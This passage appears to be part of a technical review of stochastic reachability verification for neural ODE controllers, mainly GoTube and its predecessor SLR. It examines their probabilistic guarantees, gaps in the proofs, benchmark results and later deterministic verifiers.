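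SLR cannot always determine whether any trajectory enters the unsafe region. If the enclosure stays clear of that region, the user can conclude that none does, with an error probability of at most γ. If it overlaps the region, the user can lower μ and search again, but this may never settle the question, because the overlap may lie in a part of the ellipsoid that no trajectory reaches. In that case, no value of μ above 1 will remove it.

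The search could also be finite without randomness. Given λ, a verifier could cover the whole surface with finitely many safety regions and be certain of the result. In the two-dimensional example, once the climb has found the maximum, 32 evenly spaced points are enough for certainty, whereas the repaired stopping rule needs 93 random points for 95% confidence. But random points are easy to draw in high dimensions, where an efficient covering is hard to construct.

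In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues say that predicting these networks' behaviour exactly is "impossible, that is, undecidable", because their equations have no closed-form solution. The lack of a formula doesn't make a problem undecidable. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no solution in radicals, yet a computer can find its real solution, about 1.1673, to any number of digits.

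## How did GoTube make the method usable, and how do later verifiers compare?

Nobody has published benchmark results for SLR. Gruenbacher and colleagues report in the GoTube paper that their implementation ran out of time even on the Dubins car, a textbook model of a steered vehicle with only a few state variables. They had already fixed the problems with sampling and vanishing gradients. They say it was slow because the interval bounds on the Lipschitz constant scale badly, gradient search takes longer than a simpler local search, and following many starting states takes a lot of computation.

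GoTube changes the earlier method in three ways. It estimates the Lipschitz constant statistically, so it doesn't have to pass intervals through the equations. It draws more random points instead of running a gradient search. It also computes batches of trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor, using JAX, a Python library for fast numerical work.

GoTube also continues its samples from the previous time, whereas SLR begins every search at time 0. Following one sample to each of 100 equally spaced times takes SLR 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 integration steps. GoTube takes 100, so its running time grows in proportion to the time horizon. In the public code, *stochastic_reachtube.py* has one function that advances existing trajectories by a single step and another that brings new points forward from time 0. The drawback of reusing samples is that one unlucky set can spoil many reachsets.

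### How GoTube sizes a cap

GoTube's version of the safety region is the Lipschitz cap. For each sampled point x, GoTube computes λₓ, the norm of the deformation gradient F at that point. This is how much the flow stretches distances right at x, and an ordinary solver can compute it. The stretching may be larger nearby, so GoTube also needs Δλ, a limit on how fast it changes from point to point. Within a distance r of x, the stretching is then at most λₓ + Δλ·r, and d can rise by at most (λₓ + Δλ·r)·r. The cap may extend until that rise uses up the room left below μm̄:

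Δλ·r² + λₓ·r = μm̄ − d(x)

The positive solution is the cap's radius:

r = (−λₓ + √(λₓ² + 4Δλ(μm̄ − d(x)))) / 2Δλ

If the stretching is the same everywhere, the first equation reduces to SLR's formula. In the earlier two-variable example, the cap at the sample maximum had a radius of 0.0100. If the stretching could change by 100 per unit of distance, the radius would shrink to 0.0078.

No formula gives Δλ, so GoTube estimates it, using a procedure that Gruenbacher and colleagues describe in a December 2021 version of the paper with full proofs. GoTube draws m random pairs of starting points, divides each pair's difference in stretching by the distance between the two points, and keeps the largest ratio. It repeats this n times and fits a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest ratios, because maxima of many independent draws tend to follow this family of curves. It then lowers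 the fitted curve by two safety margins, one for the misfit between curve and data and one for the limited number of repetitions, and takes Δλ from the upper end of the lowered curve, at the quantile √(1 − γ).

Because of the second margin, high confidence requires many samples. If the margin is larger than 1 − √(1 − γ), the lowered curve never reaches the required quantile and Δλ doesn't exist. Avoiding this takes at least 2,900 independent maxima for 95% confidence and about 105,000 for 99%, and each maximum needs at least one fresh pair of points. The paper's 99% tube for the Dubins car used 20,000 samples, enough for only 10,000 independent pairs. Unless GoTube drew extra points that this figure leaves out, the tube didn't meet the conditions of the paper's proof.

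### From random pairs to the worst point

The proof has a more basic gap. The procedure gives a limit for random pairs, whose ratio is at most Δλ with probability at least 1 − γ. The proof then applies that limit to every point in a cap, and finally to x\*, the start of the furthest trajectory, for which it "obviously holds" according to the December 2021 version. But x\* isn't chosen at random, and the flow may well behave unusually where it carries trajectories furthest.

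In twelve dimensions, a cap with a radius about a third of the ball's covers only a millionth of the surface. If the stretching changed only inside such a cap, fewer than one in five batches of 100,000 random pairs would include a point from it, so the stretching would look constant in most batches. The points in a random pair also tend to lie far apart, so their ratios smooth out steep local changes.

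Neubauer and Grosu (2022) review the group's methods in *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Models with Lagrangian Techniques* and give a different way to compute Δλ, using an upper confidence limit for the average ratio. This is weaker still, because the average can be low while the ratio near x\* is high.

Even with a perfect Δλ, the stopping rule would still have a problem. GoTube's proof keeps SLR's formula for the confidence, which counts every cap with its own radius. Points with small distances get large caps, and the formula assigns those caps a good chance of containing x\* even when they are nowhere near it. SLR's climbs hide much of this fault, since on a simple landscape they reach the maximum anyway, but GoTube has no climbs.

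Suppose a flow acts on a ball of radius 1 in twelve dimensions, leaving the first coordinate alone and shrinking the other eleven almost to nothing. The distance d is then the size of the first coordinate, and the furthest state lies at distance 1. The stretching is 1 everywhere, so Δλ is zero and the estimate from random pairs can't go wrong. With μ = 1.1, the enclosure contains the furthest state only if some sample has a distance of at least 0.909, which is true of about one random point in 60,000. The formula gives 95% confidence after roughly a thousand samples, when the real chance that the enclosure contains the furthest state is about 2%. GoTube would need about 180,000 samples for a true 95%, whereas SLR would need a single climb.

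For twelve variables and μ = 1.1, the cautious sample count from SLR's theorem is over 10¹², far more than one graphics processor can simulate in an hour. GoTube's runs on twelve-variable systems finished within an hour, so their reported confidence must depend on the large caps.

### A change in what the theorem promises

In the December 2021 version, m\* is the largest distance over the whole initial ball. In the final paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues define it as the largest distance among m points x₁, …, xₘ, for "any m-dimensional set" of them, a wording that can be read in two ways. Neubauer and Grosu repeat this definition.

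If "any" means any set fixed in advance, the gap in the proof remains, because the set could consist of x\* alone. If it means m points drawn at random, the step from random pairs is easier to defend, but it gives only the much weaker guarantee that m further random starts will probably all stay inside the enclosure. A rare start that leads to an accident could still escape it.

The weaker guarantee is also easy to meet without caps. If the radius is the largest distance among N random points, all m new points stay inside with probability N/(N + m), because each of the N + m points is equally likely to be the furthest. For 95% confidence and m = 100, that takes 1,900 samples in any number of dimensions. In the twelve-dimensional example, a typical enclosure after a thousand samples misses the furthest state but contains the states reached from all but about one in 30,000 random starts. GoTube's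 tubes may therefore describe typical behaviour very well and still be unsafe as a worst-case guarantee.

As in SLR, the solver adds a smaller uncertainty, because its error tolerance isn't a proven bound on the actual error. The code sets the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰, far smaller than a starting radius of 10⁻⁴.

### What the tests measured

Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube on a workstation with one graphics processor and limited each run in the main comparisons to one hour. For the first comparison, they took the benchmarks, starting radii and time horizons from the LRT-NG paper and set μ to 1.1. They scored the results by the average volume of the reachsets, where smaller was better.

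| Benchmark | GoTube at 99% | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (chemical oscillator) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow\*) |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow\*, LRT) |
| Robot arm | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) |
| Dubins car | 0.026 | 0.045 (Flow\*) |
| Cardiac cell | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) |
| Pole and cart, liquid time-constant network | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) |
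| Pole and cart, continuous-time recurrent network | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) |

Later in the paper they write that GoTube "outperformed in all cases the symbolic techniques", but in their table it loses on two of the five classical systems and ties on one. On the cardiac cell, its volume was almost twelve times LRT-NG's, and only CAPD did worse. A few paragraphs later, they concede that GoTube may not win on small tasks over short horizons unless μ is very small. A smaller μ wouldn't have closed the gap on the cardiac cell, because lowering it from 1.1 to 1 would cut the volume by a factor of only 3.1 even in twelve dimensions. The likelier reason is the shape of the reachsets, which they describe as balls for GoTube, while LRT-NG fits ellipsoids. The code also has an option for ellipsoids.

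GoTube did far better on the two neural controllers, although comparing volumes in many dimensions exaggerates the difference. For the recurrent network, a volume three million times smaller corresponds to a radius about 3.5 times smaller.

GoTube's advantage is clearer in the longer runs. At 95% confidence, it built tubes for both neural controllers up to 10 seconds, while LRT, LRT-NG, CAPD and Flow\* all returned infinite or undefined values. For the recurrent network, GoTube's average volume was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, equal to that of a twelve-dimensional ball of radius 0.026, which is about 260 times the starting radius. On the Dubins car, the three rival tubes in the comparison blew up at around 20 seconds, while GoTube's continued to 40 seconds.

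A further test on the robot arm also suggests that GoTube does better when overestimates have time or room to build up. LRT-NG's tube was tighter over the first 3.5 seconds, but GoTube's volume was about 60 times smaller between 10 and 40 seconds. With a starting ball ten times as wide, GoTube's volume was about 230 times smaller over the first 2.5 seconds.

However, volume measures only how tight a tube is. A tube that missed some trajectories would be smaller and would score better. The comparison favours GoTube because, unlike the rival tools, it didn't have to enclose every reachable state. The experiments measured volume, time horizon and running time, but not how often a tube left out a reachable state. Repeated runs on a linear system with a known maximum would have tested that with little computation.

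The last experiment used longer running times to get tighter tubes for three new models with continuous-time recurrent networks, the largest of which had 16 state variables. Lowering μ shrank the tubes, but computing the tightest ones for one model took several hours. The paper gives the smallest volume for the 16-variable model as 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the text and 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in a caption, so at least one is wrong.

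Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of variables still affects GoTube's performance exponentially. GoTube also can't handle neural stochastic differential equations, in which noise enters the system as it runs. And it needs equations for the environment as well as the network. Neubauer and Grosu point out that such equations are often unavailable in applications such as autonomous driving.

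### Later uses and later verifiers

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube in a way that depends much less on the guarantee. It trains a novice controller to imitate an expert and uses a tube around the expert's usual states to decide which of them should be in control. The expert takes over when the state's distance from the tube's centre exceeds a certain multiple of the tube's radius. Two of the six authors, Sophie Neubauer (formerly Gruenbacher) and Radu Grosu, also worked on GoTube.

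They tested the method on four simulated tasks, including two pendulums and a four-legged robot, with μ = 1.1 and γ = 0.2. Control switched between expert and novice less often than with LazyDAgger, an earlier method that trains a separate network to predict when the novice will go wrong. Setting γ = 0.2 gives 80% confidence, which would be poor for a safety proof. Here, a tube that is too narrow mainly wastes the expert's time, while one that is too wide does more harm because training ends before the novice is good enough. The published GoTube algorithm needs the derivatives of the system's equations to compute F, which doesn't fit Lemmel and colleagues' description of it as suitable for opaque controllers whose gradients are unavailable.

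Several later verifiers for neural ODEs have returned to deterministic guarantees. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended NNV, a tool for verifying neural networks, in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). Their version accepts models that mix neural ODE layers with ordinary ones, including image classifiers, whereas GoTube treats the whole system as one differential equation. NNV's enclosures contain every reachable state, but they can become loose, as LRT-NG's do.

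GAINS, introduced by Zeqiri and colleagues in 2022, also verifies classifiers, as well as models that forecast time series. An adaptive solver normally chooses its step size from a continuous range, so slightly different inputs can lead to different sequences of steps. GAINS restricts the solver to a limited set of step sizes, so it can represent the possible sequences as a graph and pass bounds along it. The bounds are certain, but they apply to the solver's output, not to the exact solution of the differential equation. That is arguably the right target for a deployed classifier, since users get the solver's output.

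Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel published two further deterministic methods in 2025. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* replaces the system with one twice its size. A single trajectory of the larger system gives the lower and upper corners of a box around all reachable states. This is fast, but the boxes are looser than the shapes that more elaborate tools use. One variant follows only the boundary of the starting set, for the same reason that SLR searches only the surface of its ball. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* bounds the difference between a neural ODE and the corresponding residual network, so a user can verify whichever is easier and enlarge the result by that bound to draw a conclusion about the other. Both methods were tested on much simpler problems than keeping a pole upright for ten seconds. The first used a spiral and a system that settles to a fixed point, and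 the second used only the fixed-point system.
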